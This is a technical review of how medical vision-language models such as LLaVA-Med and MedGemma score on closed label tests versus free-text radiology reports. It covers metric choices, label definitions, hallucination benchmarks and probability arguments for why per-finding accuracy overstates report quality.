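Recall, as Li and colleagues use it for open questions, is the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer:

recall = words of the correct answer that the model used / all words of the correct answer

Suppose the question is where the effusion is, and the correct answer is "left side". A model that writes "There is an effusion on the left side and a fractured rib on the right" includes both words, so its recall is 2/2, or 100%. The fracture could be invented without affecting the score, because the denominator counts only the words of the correct answer. An answer that named every part of the chest would also score well. Word-level F1, which the MedGemma developers use, does penalize extra words and would give this answer only 0.24, but it would penalize a true and useful addition just as much.

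In one of its published conversations, LLaVA-Med was asked whether a patient had any implanted devices. It answered that there were several, which "may include" endotracheal tubes (breathing tubes), central venous catheters "and/or" pulmonary artery catheters. The caption mentions only an endotracheal tube. Naming the tube would raise the model's recall, and the two extra devices would not lower it. Li and colleagues present the exchange as an example of a precise answer, but a doctor could not tell from it which devices were there.

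### LLaVA-Med's chat score

To test longer answers, Li and colleagues wrote 193 questions about 50 new images. GPT-4 answered each question from the caption and the article text, and LLaVA-Med answered it from the image. GPT-4 then gave each answer one overall score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Li and colleagues reported LLaVA-Med's score as a percentage of GPT-4's.

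LLaVA-Med scored 50.2% overall, compared with 36.1% for LLaVA, the general model it started from. It did better on the 143 conversational questions (55.1%) than on the 50 requests for a detailed description (36.4%), the task closest to writing a report. A version trained only through the caption stage scored 23.3%, below the original LLaVA, because it had lost much of its ability to follow varied instructions.

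The 50.2% is an overall grade, not the share of statements that were true. GPT-4 wrote the training conversations, the conversational test questions and the comparison answers, and it assigned the grades, all without seeing an image, so the test may reward answers that resemble GPT-4's. The 50.2% also comes from the general assistant, not from the fine-tuned copies that got the high scores on closed questions, such as 91% on PathVQA.

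### MedGemma 4B: 88.9 and 40.5 for the same task

Sellergren and colleagues report two macro F1 scores for MedGemma 4B on MIMIC-CXR, 88.9 and 40.5, both covering the same five findings. The main known difference between the two test sets is how the testers decided the correct answers.

The *MedGemma Technical Report* describes both methods. The first set came from earlier work on a model called Med-Gemini. Radiologists had reviewed its labels, and the testers left out any finding whose label was missing or uncertain. For the second set, the testers used the dataset's original labels, which a program had extracted from the radiologists' reports, and counted any finding with a missing or uncertain label as absent.

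In a hypothetical example, a model detects edema with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Among 1,000 X-rays, radiologists report edema as present in 150, absent in 100, and uncertain or not mentioned in the other 750. On the 250 clear cases, the model correctly flags 120 of the 150 patients with edema and wrongly flags 20 of the 100 without it, so its F1 is 0.83. If the tester counts the other 750 as negative, the model gets 150 more false alarms, some of which may be correct detections, and the same model's F1 falls to 0.55.

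Gemma 3 4B, MedGemma's base model, also scored far higher on the first set than on the second, at 81.2 and 26.7. The 88.9 therefore depends partly on the test. Reviewed labels do not guarantee a high score either. On ChestX-ray14, where radiologists had also reviewed the labels, MedGemma 4B's macro F1 was 50.1 for three other findings (lung opacity, pneumothorax and fracture). On CheXpert, it was 48.1 for the original five findings. The model was not trained on either collection.

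The journal paper's classification table also contains a misleading comparison. It lists MedGemma's score as 40.5 and the best earlier result as 51.6, from Med-PaLM M. But 51.6 matches the macro F1 that Tu and colleagues calculated from Med-PaLM M's generated reports, and Med-PaLM M's highest score for direct classification was 41.6. The table seems to compare a text score with a label score, which makes MedGemma look about 11 points worse than Med-PaLM M at classification when the two are roughly equal.

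### MedGemma's reports

MedGemma 4B's reports had a RadGraph F1 of 29.5 on MIMIC-CXR. The developers generated them with the pretrained checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the final stage of training, because it imitated the style of MIMIC-CXR reports more closely. The finished model wrote more like Gemma 3. RadGraph F1 is sensitive to style, so the 29.5 partly measures how well the checkpoint had learned the writing style of one hospital's radiologists.

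Further training on MIMIC-CXR reports raised the score by less than one point, to 30.3. Sellergren and colleagues attribute this score to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes reports and is rewarded for good ones. The 2025 technical report attributes it to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce existing reports.

A radiologist compared MedGemma's reports with the originals on 306 cases while looking at the X-rays, and rated the generated report equal or superior in 68% of normal studies and 49% of abnormal ones. According to the technical report, this radiologist was the only rater and was asked to stay neutral, but knew which reports came from the model. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the blinded ranking of Med-PaLM M.

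The difference between normal and abnormal X-rays matters more than either number, because using the same "normal" text for every patient would do well on the healthy ones. On abnormal X-rays, where the model had to find and describe something, the rater preferred the original about half the time.

The rater could judge that the original report contained more relevant findings but that both reports would lead to the same correct treatment. A generated report could therefore omit relevant findings and still count toward the 81% that would lead to the same or a better clinical decision. This is why that figure is higher than the other two. About one report in five did not meet this standard.

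### A better classifier with weaker reports

Med-Gemini, a larger medical model based on Gemini that Google introduced in 2024, can be compared with MedGemma because the MedGemma developers reused its test sets and rating scale. Med-Gemini had a higher macro F1 on the reviewed MIMIC-CXR labels, 90.7 against 88.9, but its reports had a lower RadGraph F1, 24.4 against 29.5. Raters judged that 81% of MedGemma's reports would lead to the same or a better decision, against 73% for Med-Gemini in an earlier rating.

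The models' ranking therefore reverses between labels and text. The difference in label scores is small, and MedGemma's advantage on RadGraph F1 may come from imitating the reporting style. Imitation is a weaker explanation for the expert ratings, but those come from separate studies, and differences in how strict the raters were could account for some of the eight points.

On SLAKE, where answers are short, MedGemma 4B and LLaVA-Med had almost the same accuracy on closed questions (87.6% and 86.8%), but their recall on open questions was 63.3% and 87.1%. LLaVA-Med had been fine-tuned for this dataset, so it had learned how answers in the dataset are worded. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model, got 78.6% of the closed questions right but had a recall of only 40.4% on the open ones. Recall gives no credit for paraphrases, so the 40.4% does not show how often Gemini's open answers were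 wrong.

### Physicians' ratings of MedGemma's open answers

Three physicians per question also rated open answers by MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B. They found 18.5% of Gemma 3's answers inaccurate and 15.4% of MedGemma's, a relative decrease that Sellergren and colleagues put at about 17%.

The questions came from a text-only set of 130 open-ended medical questions, so these ratings concern medical knowledge rather than how well a model describes an image. The sample is also small. If each answer counts once, the percentages correspond to 20 and 24 inaccurate answers, and a difference of four could easily be due to chance. Sellergren and colleagues also caution that raters vary.

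The same two models differed much more on label tests that used text. MedGemma 4B scored 64.1% on MedQA, and Gemma 3 4B scored 52.4%. Other researchers tested both on the hard part of MedHallu, a benchmark in which a model must tell a correct answer from a plausible false one. MedGemma's normalized score was 0.50 and Gemma's was 0.09. Yet physicians found only slightly fewer inaccuracies in MedGemma's writing than in Gemma's.

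### MedGemma 1.5: an average of labels and text

Google's next version, MedGemma 1.5 4B, can also process whole CT and MRI scans and full microscope slides. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its performance on ordinary images in one "medical image interpretation" score, the unweighted average of seven results. Six are label scores for X-ray, skin, tissue and retina images, and the seventh is RadGraph F1 for generated reports.

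The average, calculated from the report's results table using the reviewed labels for MIMIC-CXR, is 59.4 for MedGemma 1 4B and 61.9 for version 1.5. About two-thirds of this increase comes from one label task, grading diabetic eye disease, where accuracy rose from 64.9% to 76.8%. Readers can't tell from the average alone whether a model writes usable reports, because the text score has a weight of only one-seventh. A model with version 1.5's label scores and a RadGraph F1 of zero for its reports would still average 58.1.

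Macro F1 on the reviewed MIMIC-CXR labels hardly changed between the two versions, from 88.9 to 89.5, while RadGraph F1 rose from 21.9 to 27.2. Among the general models in the same table, Gemini 3 Flash had a higher macro F1 than Gemini 3 Pro (88.4 versus 85.0) but a much lower RadGraph F1 (7.4 versus 20.8). Flash's reports may have been worse, but a different style or length could also produce such a low score, and the table has no expert ratings to show which explanation is right.

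The 21.9 for the first MedGemma conflicts with the 29.5 its developers published earlier. The new evaluation used revised prompts and may also have switched from the pretrained checkpoint to the finished model. If so, the change of checkpoint and prompts affected the text score more than the new release did.

Version 1.5 also got worse on one text measure, with its word-level F1 on SLAKE falling from 72.3 to 59.8. The developers call this a minor regression and point out that the benchmark relies on word overlap with answers that follow no standard form. That objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the earlier score.

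### The results side by side

In this table, "reviewed" and "original" refer to the two kinds of MIMIC-CXR labels, and all macro F1 scores cover the same five findings.

| Model | Label score | Automatic text score | Rating of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2 (2023, text only) | MedQA accuracy 86.5% | none | Preferred to physicians' answers on 8 of 9 criteria |
| Med-PaLM M 84B (2023) | Macro F1 36.8 | Macro F1 51.6; RadGraph F1 26.7 | Preferred to the original in 40.5% of cases; 0.25 errors and 0.12 omissions per report |
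| LLaVA-Med (2023) | SLAKE closed accuracy 86.8% | SLAKE open recall 87.1% | 50.2% of GPT-4's score, for a version without fine-tuning on SLAKE |
| Med-Gemini (2024) | Macro F1 90.7 (reviewed) | RadGraph F1 24.4 | 73% lead to the same or a better decision |
| MedGemma 4B (2025) | Macro F1 88.9 (reviewed), 40.5 (original) | RadGraph F1 29.5 | 81% lead to the same or a better decision |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (2026) | Macro F1 89.5 (reviewed), 41.5 (original) | RadGraph F1 27.2 | none |

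The three label scores based on reviewed labels can be compared with one another, as can the two based on original labels. Med-PaLM M's 36.8 is only roughly comparable with the 40.5 and 41.5 because its developers selected their own set of images.

The RadGraph scores of Med-Gemini and MedGemma 4B can be compared with each other. The right comparison for MedGemma 1.5's 27.2 is the 21.9 in the MedGemma 1.5 paper, not the 29.5 in the table. Med-PaLM M wrote only the findings section, which is easier than writing the impression as well, so its 26.7 does not show that its reports were better than Med-Gemini's. The 73% and 81% use the same scale, but they come from different studies, which limits the comparison.

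Across a row, from labels to text, only Med-PaLM M's 36.8 and 51.6 are in the same units.

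## How does the same model do on the same images in both formats?

In 2026, several teams tested the same models on the same images, both with closed questions and with requests for free text. In the best-matched test, which used CT scans, all five medical models scored lower in their reports than in their yes/no answers about the same findings. Most of the drop came from reports that left out findings the same models had affirmed when asked about them directly. A test on chest X-rays produced a much bigger difference, but much of that probably comes from how the testers counted errors.

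### Errors per answer and errors per description

HalluCXR, published by Wang and Li in May 2026, tested six models on 856 chest X-rays. Each model received three prompts per image, which were a yes/no question, a request for a description, and a request for a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that might explain the image). A keyword program compared each of the 15,408 outputs with labels for 12 findings, which another program had extracted from the radiologist's report. The table gives the share of outputs with at least one fabrication or omission.

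| Model | Yes/no answer | Description | Differential diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.8% | 95.7% | 97.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 20.9% | 81.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.8% | 86.9% | 96.5% |
| InternVL2 | 33.9% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.0% | 83.2% | 98.8% |
| BiomedCLIP (writes no free text) | 27.6% | 79.1% | 79.1% |

For the five models that write text, the error rate is 55 points higher on average for descriptions than for yes/no answers. Wang and Li therefore recommend yes/no questions as the easiest first safeguard where a clinic can use them.

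The two columns count errors differently, however. A yes/no answer can be wrong about only one finding, while a description can be wrong about any of 12, and a single mistake makes the whole description count as an error. BiomedCLIP only measures how well the image matches the name of each finding and lists the findings that pass a threshold, yet its error rate still rises by 51.5 points, almost as much as the average for the other five models. A gap of this size can therefore arise without any text generation.

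The low rates for yes/no answers are also less impressive than they look, because Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT got theirs by defaulting to "yes". Qwen2-VL usually answered "no", so it was right about 88.8% of absent findings but only 20.8% of present ones, a balanced accuracy of about 55%. GPT-5.1 had the best balanced accuracy at 74%, so no model solved even the easier format.

The choice of denominator can change an error rate just as much within one format. In *MedVH*, Gu, Yin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, write reports on 200 chest X-rays. Of the diseases it named, 66.5% were false according to the reference labels, but only 10.7% of its sentences contained a false disease. For LLaVA, the figures were 76.0% and 0.1%.

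### Normal X-rays and common findings

Wang and Li report that normal X-rays had the most severe errors, which they call a paradox. On the 153 X-rays with no positive label, the share of outputs containing an error ranged from 43% (Qwen2-VL) to 89% (Gemini 3 Flash) among the text-writing models, compared with 8% for BiomedCLIP.

These figures combine all three prompts, so they are affected by each model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no". The right answer about any named finding on a normal X-ray is "no", so Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, which tend to say "yes", were bound to do badly on these questions, and Qwen2-VL, which tends to say "no", was bound to do well. On X-rays with exactly one finding, where "no" was usually wrong, Qwen2-VL's error rate across the three prompts was 95%. The request for a differential diagnosis also encourages a model to name diseases when there are none, as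 Wang and Li acknowledge.

The claim about severity also needs a qualification. An LLM judge rated 51.9% of the errors on normal X-rays as clinically dangerous, compared with 27% to 44% on abnormal ones. But four of the six models produced outputs with at least one dangerous error more often on X-rays with a single finding than on normal ones, and only Gemini 3 Flash did so most often on normal ones. The results better support the conclusion that an error on a normal X-ray is more likely to be dangerous, presumably because it usually means reporting a disease that isn't there in a healthy person.

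The errors also varied with how common each finding was. The models most often fabricated lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and cardiomegaly (24.1%), the three most frequent findings in the test set. They missed 75% of fractures and 71% of pneumothoraces, although these rates are rough because only 18 X-rays showed a fracture and 21 a pneumothorax. Models that tend to write what radiology reports usually contain would produce this pattern.

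Asking directly about a rare finding does not always help. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a November audit of five open models, found that HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" to all 864 questions about pneumothorax, although 432 of the X-rays showed one. MedGemma 4B detected 38% of these cases, and Lingshu-7B, another medical model, detected 67%. The two models that always answered "no" also wrote fluent, unhedged explanations that listed the signs of a collapsed lung as absent. These explanations repeated the wrong answer, so a reader could not have used them to catch the mistake.

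### Are longer outputs less reliable?

In HalluCXR, outputs with an error averaged 1,297 characters, and outputs without one averaged 402. Across all outputs, length predicted errors with an area under the curve of 0.782. Wang and Li suggest that a hospital could send outputs longer than about 745 characters for human review.

Much of this relationship between length and errors comes from mixing formats, since yes/no answers are short and seldom count as errors, while descriptions are long and usually do. The area under the curve falls to 0.645 among descriptions alone and to 0.449, slightly worse than chance, among yes/no answers. It stays high for differential diagnoses, at 0.789, but about two-thirds of the error-free outputs in that format came from BiomedCLIP, whose outputs are always short. Comparing models also doesn't suggest that writing more is worse in itself, since GPT-5.1 wrote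 the longest descriptions, yet fewer of them contained an error than those of Gemini 3 Flash or InternVL2.

### How reliable are the error counts?

Two HalluCXR co-authors with clinical informatics training checked 250 outputs by hand. The keyword program agreed well with their assessments, with an F1 of 0.959, but the LLM judge flagged 34 of the 38 outputs they considered free of errors. This makes the figures on dangerous errors less reliable, since most of them depend on the judge. The rates in the table are unaffected because they come from the keyword program.

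Agreement with the humans does not make the labels correct. Besides findings that the radiologist left out, *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) points to doubtful wording in the radiologist's report, phrases in the generated text that the program misses, and the program's own mistakes. The audit therefore replaces "hallucination" with "automated report-label discordance". The term is clumsy but accurate, and it fits HalluCXR's descriptions especially well because the program can record up to 12 disagreements for each one.

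### The same findings, scored with the same formula

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose and Describe*, avoided the problem of unequal counting by getting 18 judgments per chest CT scan from each format. They asked five medical models 18 separate yes/no questions about each scan, one per condition. They then asked the same models for a comprehensive report on the scan and used a text classifier to convert it into the same 18 labels. They compared both sets of judgments with the same reference labels. The table gives percentages averaged over the 18 conditions.

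| Model | F1, yes/no | F1, report | Precision, yes/no | Precision, report | Recall, yes/no | Recall, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 20.6 | 13.7 | 33.7 | 39.4 | 27.9 | 12.4 |
| CT-CHAT | 31.4 | 17.8 | 22.7 | 37.4 | 85.0 | 18.1 |
| RadSight-8B | 49.7 | 34.6 | 45.1 | 43.9 | 66.8 | 30.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 24.6 | 7.1 | 27.5 | 28.6 | 59.3 | 5.4 |
| HuluMed-7B | 46.3 | 21.3 | 33.4 | 52.5 | 87.2 | 15.4 |

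Macro F1 is 7 to 25 points lower for the reports than for the yes/no answers. HuluMed-7B affirmed 87% of the present findings when asked about them but mentioned only 15% in its reports. The findings it did mention were more often right, and precision was higher in the reports for four of the five models. On this evidence, the reports scored lower because they omitted findings, not because they contained more false ones. MedGemma 1.5 had the smallest gap, but it also had the lowest yes/no score, so its score had less room to fall.

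Two of the models were also tested on abdominal CT scans covering 30 conditions, and the pattern was the same. RadSight-8B's macro F1 fell from 40.4 to 19.8, and HuluMed-7B's fell from 17.3 to 3.8.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can identify findings they then fail to report. However, a model can also reach a high recall by answering "yes" too readily, and F1 does not fully penalize this. Suppose 20 of 100 scans show a condition. A model that answers "yes" every time has a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.33. A model that mentions the condition in ten reports and is right in five has a precision of 50% and a recall of 25%, which also gives an F1 of 0.33. CT-CHAT's answers, with 85% recall and 23% precision, look more like the first case, so some of the findings it "identified" were probably lucky guesses.

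A training experiment suggests that guessing isn't the whole explanation. Fine-tuning on pairs of scans and reports improved the reports of four of the five models, but all five still scored lower on reports than they originally had on yes/no questions. The team then trained the models on the same pairs to list the positive findings before writing the report. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised recall for all five models and precision for four. MedGemma 1.5's macro F1 rose from 19.8 to 32.3. If the ordinary reports had omitted findings only because the models were suitably cautious, mentioning more findings should have lowered precision. However, the experiment can't show what the models could identify beforehand, because the lists gave them extra supervision.

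*Synergistic Perception-Reasoning Governance* (2026) describes reducing omissions without adding fabrications as the central challenge in open-ended evaluation. It tested LLaVA-Med 1.5 and newer general models such as Qwen3-VL and InternVL-3.5 on closed questions and on 490 chest X-ray reports.

### How much does the wording of a closed question matter?

A comparison between formats also depends on which closed question the tester chooses. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) compared two general models, LLaVA and Gemma 3 4B, with their medical versions, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma 4B. The models had to detect brain tumors on MRI, pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma in skin images and invasive ductal carcinoma (a breast cancer) in tissue images. Each task had 50 positive and 50 negative images and six wordings of the question.

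Reversing the order of two answer options raised MedGemma's accuracy on pneumonia from 56% to 75% on the same X-rays. The accuracy and F1 scores together imply that it detected 6 of the 50 pneumonias when "Pneumonia" was option A and 25 when it was option B. In both orders, it correctly identified all 50 X-rays without pneumonia as negative. The order therefore changed how readily the model answered "pneumonia".

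LLaVA-Med was more stable, but only because it gave the same answer for all 100 X-rays under each wording. Its accuracy was therefore always 50%, and its F1 was 0 when that answer was negative and 67 when it was positive. So an F1 in the sixties on these balanced sets is not evidence of skill. Medical training did not help consistently. On brain tumors, MedGemma had an average F1 of 83 compared with 70 for Gemma, but LLaVA-Med had 25 compared with 66 for LLaVA.

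Other closed tests show similar effects. In the journal version of the MedVH study, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models unsuitable questions and offered an option that rejected the question. When they reworded this option as "None of the above", GPT-4V's accuracy fell and LLaVA's rose, because LLaVA tended to choose that phrase anyway. When they suggested an answer in advance, CheXagent, a model trained for chest X-rays, disagreed with 96% of the wrong suggestions but also with 77% of the right ones.

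Repeating a question does not reliably reveal such habits. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models, including MedGemma 4B, were right on about 75% of closed questions, but their wrong answers could be as confident and repeatable as their right ones.

### What happens when the model may answer freely?

McLaughlin and colleagues asked every question with and without an instruction to answer in one word. GPT-5.1 sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and refused, counting any reply without a clear answer as refused. The table shows MedGemma's results, averaged over the six wordings. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out the refusals.

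| Task | One word: correct | Free: correct | Free: refused | Free: correct among clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumor | 79% | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| Pneumonia | 70% | 43% | 27% | 59% |
| Skin cancer | 58% | 32% | 53% | 67% |
| Breast cancer tissue | 51% | 24% | 55% | 53% |

MedGemma gave fewer correct answers on every task when it could answer freely, mainly because it often did not commit to an answer. This looks like an advantage on skin images, where its clear answers were right more often than its one-word answers. It was not an advantage on pneumonia, where MedGemma refused about a quarter of the time and was less accurate on the rest. Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on how the model is used. A doctor may prefer no answer to a guess, but a refusal that depends on the wording of the question is not informative about the patient. When the question was just whether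 the image contained pneumonia, MedGemma refused to answer for all 100 X-rays if it could write freely, but for only one if it had to use one word.

The team also tested whether a free description contains information that a one-word answer loses. Each model described the image in detail, and GPT-5.1 then judged from the description alone whether the disease was present. The paper reports gains of about 10 to 23 F1 points over one-word answers on pneumonia and skin cancer, and almost none on the easiest and hardest tasks.

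The largest gains came from Gemma, whose F1 rose from 54 to 65 on pneumonia and from 42 to 65 on skin cancer. Gemma had refused 24% and 37% of the one-word questions on these tasks, while GPT-5.1 never refused. The F1 scores count refusals as errors, and on the one-word questions Gemma did answer, its F1 was already 76 and 71. Its improvement therefore seems to come largely from no longer refusing. An F1 of 65 is also slightly below what a model would get by always answering "yes". MedGemma, which almost never refused a one-word question, gained only five F1 points on pneumonia, and its accuracy stayed at about 70%.

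Free text preserved some information that a refusal would have discarded, but there is little sign that the descriptions contained more diagnostic information than a clear one-word answer. GPT-5.1 could also reach the right diagnosis from a description with several invented details, so a correct diagnosis doesn't show that the description was accurate. Some of the prompts for descriptions also named the disease, a hint the model would not have when drafting an ordinary report.

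### Do the best models at labels write the best text?

Label scores could still be useful for choosing between models, even if every model loses accuracy in free text. In the MedVH results, CheXagent had both the highest accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions (41% to 54%, depending on the set) and the highest F1 for diseases in its reports (0.506). But 46% of the diseases it named in reports were false, and when asked about an abnormality that was absent, it answered "yes" 62% of the time.

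Among the lower-ranked models, the ranking was less consistent. LLaVA did better than GPT-4V on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, but its reports had an F1 of 0.194, compared with 0.338 for GPT-4V. Gu and colleagues explain that LLaVA ignored the options that rejected the question and chose at random among the rest, which raised its score without requiring any medical knowledge. All the models in this comparison are now old.

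The company Harrison.ai tested more recent models in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), using about 16,000 closed questions on X-rays and a written test that imitates part of the British radiology exam. For the written test, a model described the findings in 25 abnormal cases per sheet, and an LLM judge marked each sheet out of 125. The first two columns below are averages calculated from the report's breakdowns of the closed scores by question type and by body part.

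| Model | Closed, from question types | Closed, from body parts | Written cases, mean of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 82% | 81% | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 76% | 44.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 69% | 68% | 36.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60% | 60% | 23.6 |
| MedGemma 27B | 75% | 62% | 21.7 |
| MedGemma 4B | 73% | 65% | 17.7 |

The two closed columns cover almost the same questions, so they should nearly match. They do for the first four models but not for the two MedGemma models, so at least one breakdown must contain an error. In the breakdown by body part, the closed scores put the models in roughly the same order as the written scores. In the breakdown by question type, MedGemma 27B is close behind GPT-5.4 on closed questions but scores less than half as high on written cases.

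Even among the four models with consistent scores, closed scores poorly predict how far apart the models are on written cases. Harrison.Rad 1.5 leads GPT-5.4 by five points on closed questions and by 19 marks on written cases. This is the developer's own test, and it limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens per answer while allowing GPT-5.4 512 and the MedGemma models 500. The closed and written questions also used different sets of images.

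MedGemma 4B's accuracy also depended on the type of closed question. It chose the right diagnosis from the listed options 75% of the time, but it was right only 54% of the time when deciding whether an X-ray was normal or abnormal, where guessing would give 50%. A model that drafts reports has to decide whether the X-ray is normal for every patient, without a list of diagnoses to choose from.

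## Why can good judgments on single findings still add up to a wrong report?

A report combines many judgments, most of them about findings that few patients have. Simple probability explains why a model that does well on each judgment can still write many reports with errors.

### Fourteen judgments at 95% accuracy

Suppose a model judges 14 findings on every X-ray with 95% accuracy on each, and its errors on different findings are independent. The probability that a report has no errors is

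0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49

About 51% of its reports therefore contain at least one error, although only one judgment in 20 is wrong. For 95% of reports to be error-free, the model would have to judge each finding correctly 99.6% of the time.

In practice, errors tend to occur together. A blurred image makes several findings harder to judge, and a model that mistakes collapsed lung tissue for consolidation both omits a finding and fabricates one. The average is still 14 × 0.05, or 0.7, errors per report, but the errors are concentrated in fewer reports.

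| Pattern of errors | Reports with an error | Errors in each such report |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one per report | 70% | 1 |
| Independent | 51% | 1.4 |
| A fifth of X-rays are hard (17% of judgments wrong, against 2% on the rest) | 38% | 1.8 |
| All on the same X-rays | 5% | 14 |

In HalluCXR, 79% of BiomedCLIP's lists of 12 findings contained at least one error. If its errors had been independent and as frequent as in its yes/no answers, 98% of the lists would have contained one. The difference hints that errors cluster in the same lists, though the yes/no questions and the lists tested different mixes of findings.

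If a hospital can recognize the hard X-rays and send them to a radiologist, errors that cluster in those X-rays are easier to manage than independent errors, which may appear in any report.

### Rare findings

The 95% accuracy in this example could also hide a serious weakness. Take a finding that 2% of patients have, and a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 1,000 patients, 20 have the finding, and the model detects 18 of them. It also reports the finding in 49 of the 980 patients without it. Only 18 of its 67 positive statements are true, or about 27%. In general,

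share of positive statements that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The next table applies this formula to the same model at three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | True positives per 1,000 | False positives per 1,000 | Positive statements that are true | Negative statements that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% | 90% |
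| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% | 97% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 99.8% |

This model would look excellent on a balanced test, in which half the images show the finding. Its accuracy would be 92.5%, and 95% of its positive statements would be true. At 2% prevalence, its accuracy would rise to 94.9%, even though most of its positive statements would be false. A model that never reported the finding would have an accuracy of 98%.

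Some groups of test questions resemble clinical practice even less than a balanced set does. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes 2,548 yes/no questions about MIMIC-CXR images, including a group in which every finding was present. Answering "yes" every time scores 100% on that group. A medical model given only the question text scored 91.8% on it but 55.3% overall.

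When findings are rare, most are absent in any given patient, and each absent finding is another chance for a false positive. If a model has 95% specificity for each of 14 findings and its errors are independent, the report for a patient with none of them has a 51% chance of containing at least one fabricated finding.

A developer can reduce fabrications by requiring stronger evidence before the model reports a finding. Suppose this lowers sensitivity to 50% and raises specificity to 99.5%. Among the same 1,000 patients, the model now makes about 15 positive statements, of which 10, or two-thirds, are true, but it omits the finding in half the patients who have it. Raising the share of true statements to 90% at the original sensitivity would require a specificity of 99.8%.

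### Choosing what to write

A question about a named finding gives the model a hint, because people usually ask about findings they have some reason to suspect. In the example above, a positive result is 18 times as likely in a patient with the finding as in one without it (90% against 5%). If the chance that the finding is present starts at 2%, a positive result raises it to 27%. In a test like Wang and Li's, where the finding in the question was present 79% of the time, the same result raises the chance from 79% to 98.5%.

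A model could therefore be right to answer "yes" when asked about a finding and also right to leave it out of an unprompted report. This may explain some of the cases where CT models affirmed a finding in a yes/no answer but omitted it from the report. It does not justify omitting plainly visible findings, and it does not help a patient whose rare disease the report never mentions.

A report can also be wrong in many more ways than the answer to a yes/no question, which can be wrong in only one. Fourteen findings, each present or absent, have 2¹⁴ (16,384) combinations, of which one is right for a given X-ray. If each present finding can also be on the left, the right or both sides, and small, moderate or large, there are ten options per finding (nine descriptions plus "absent") and 10¹⁴ possible reports.

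Each detail in a report adds a chance of error. "A moderate left pleural effusion, larger than before" is fully correct only if the model gets the presence, side, size and change right. If it has a 90% chance of getting each detail right when the preceding ones are right, the whole statement will be correct about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

A single image does not show change over time, but a model can still describe it. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes a report by the model CvT2DistilGPT2 that begins "in comparison with the study of there is little change". The date is missing after "study of", which suggests that the model learned the phrase from reports without dates.

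### Generating is at least as hard as recognizing errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a language model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when telling valid texts from invalid ones, minus two correction terms. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

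The theorem divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. A text belongs to E whether it contains one falsehood or ten. The training texts follow a probability distribution p that contains no errors, and the model learns its own distribution p̂. Its generative error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to the texts in E.

The judging task is called "Is-It-Valid". Half of its items are texts from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. Nobody asks the model a question. Instead, a text counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is err_iiv. The theorem is

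err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives to the same texts. Ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word, tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit its training data better just by scaling the probabilities of those texts up or down.

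The proof treats the rule's two kinds of mistake separately:

- **Errors that the rule accepts.** Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging task. The model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- **Valid texts that the rule rejects.** Suppose these make up a share b of the training distribution, and so b/2 of the judging task. The model must give a total probability of at least b − δ to the texts below the threshold. The valid texts there can take up at most |V| × 1/|E| of it, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest, at least b − |V|/|E| − δ, goes to errors.

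Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

Suppose people ask a model on what date in 2025 each of many patients had an operation. There are 365 possible dates and one is right. "I don't know" also counts as valid, so each question has two valid answers and 364 errors. In the training distribution, the answer is always the right date, but the model has seen the dates for only half the patients. It answers correctly for those and gives every date a probability of 1/365 for the other patients.

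The threshold is 1/364, so the rule rejects every date for the unseen patients, including the right ones. The right dates for unseen patients make up a quarter of the judging task, so err_iiv is 0.25. In this example δ is 0, and the theorem gives

err ≥ 2 × 0.25 − 2/364 ≈ 0.495

The model's actual error rate is half of 364/365, or about 0.499, so the bound is very close.

Now suppose the model answers "I don't know" for every unseen patient. It makes no errors, although err_iiv is still 0.25. The model gives a high probability to an answer that the training distribution never contains, which raises δ to 0.5. The theorem still holds, but its bound is slightly below zero and so doesn't constrain the error rate.

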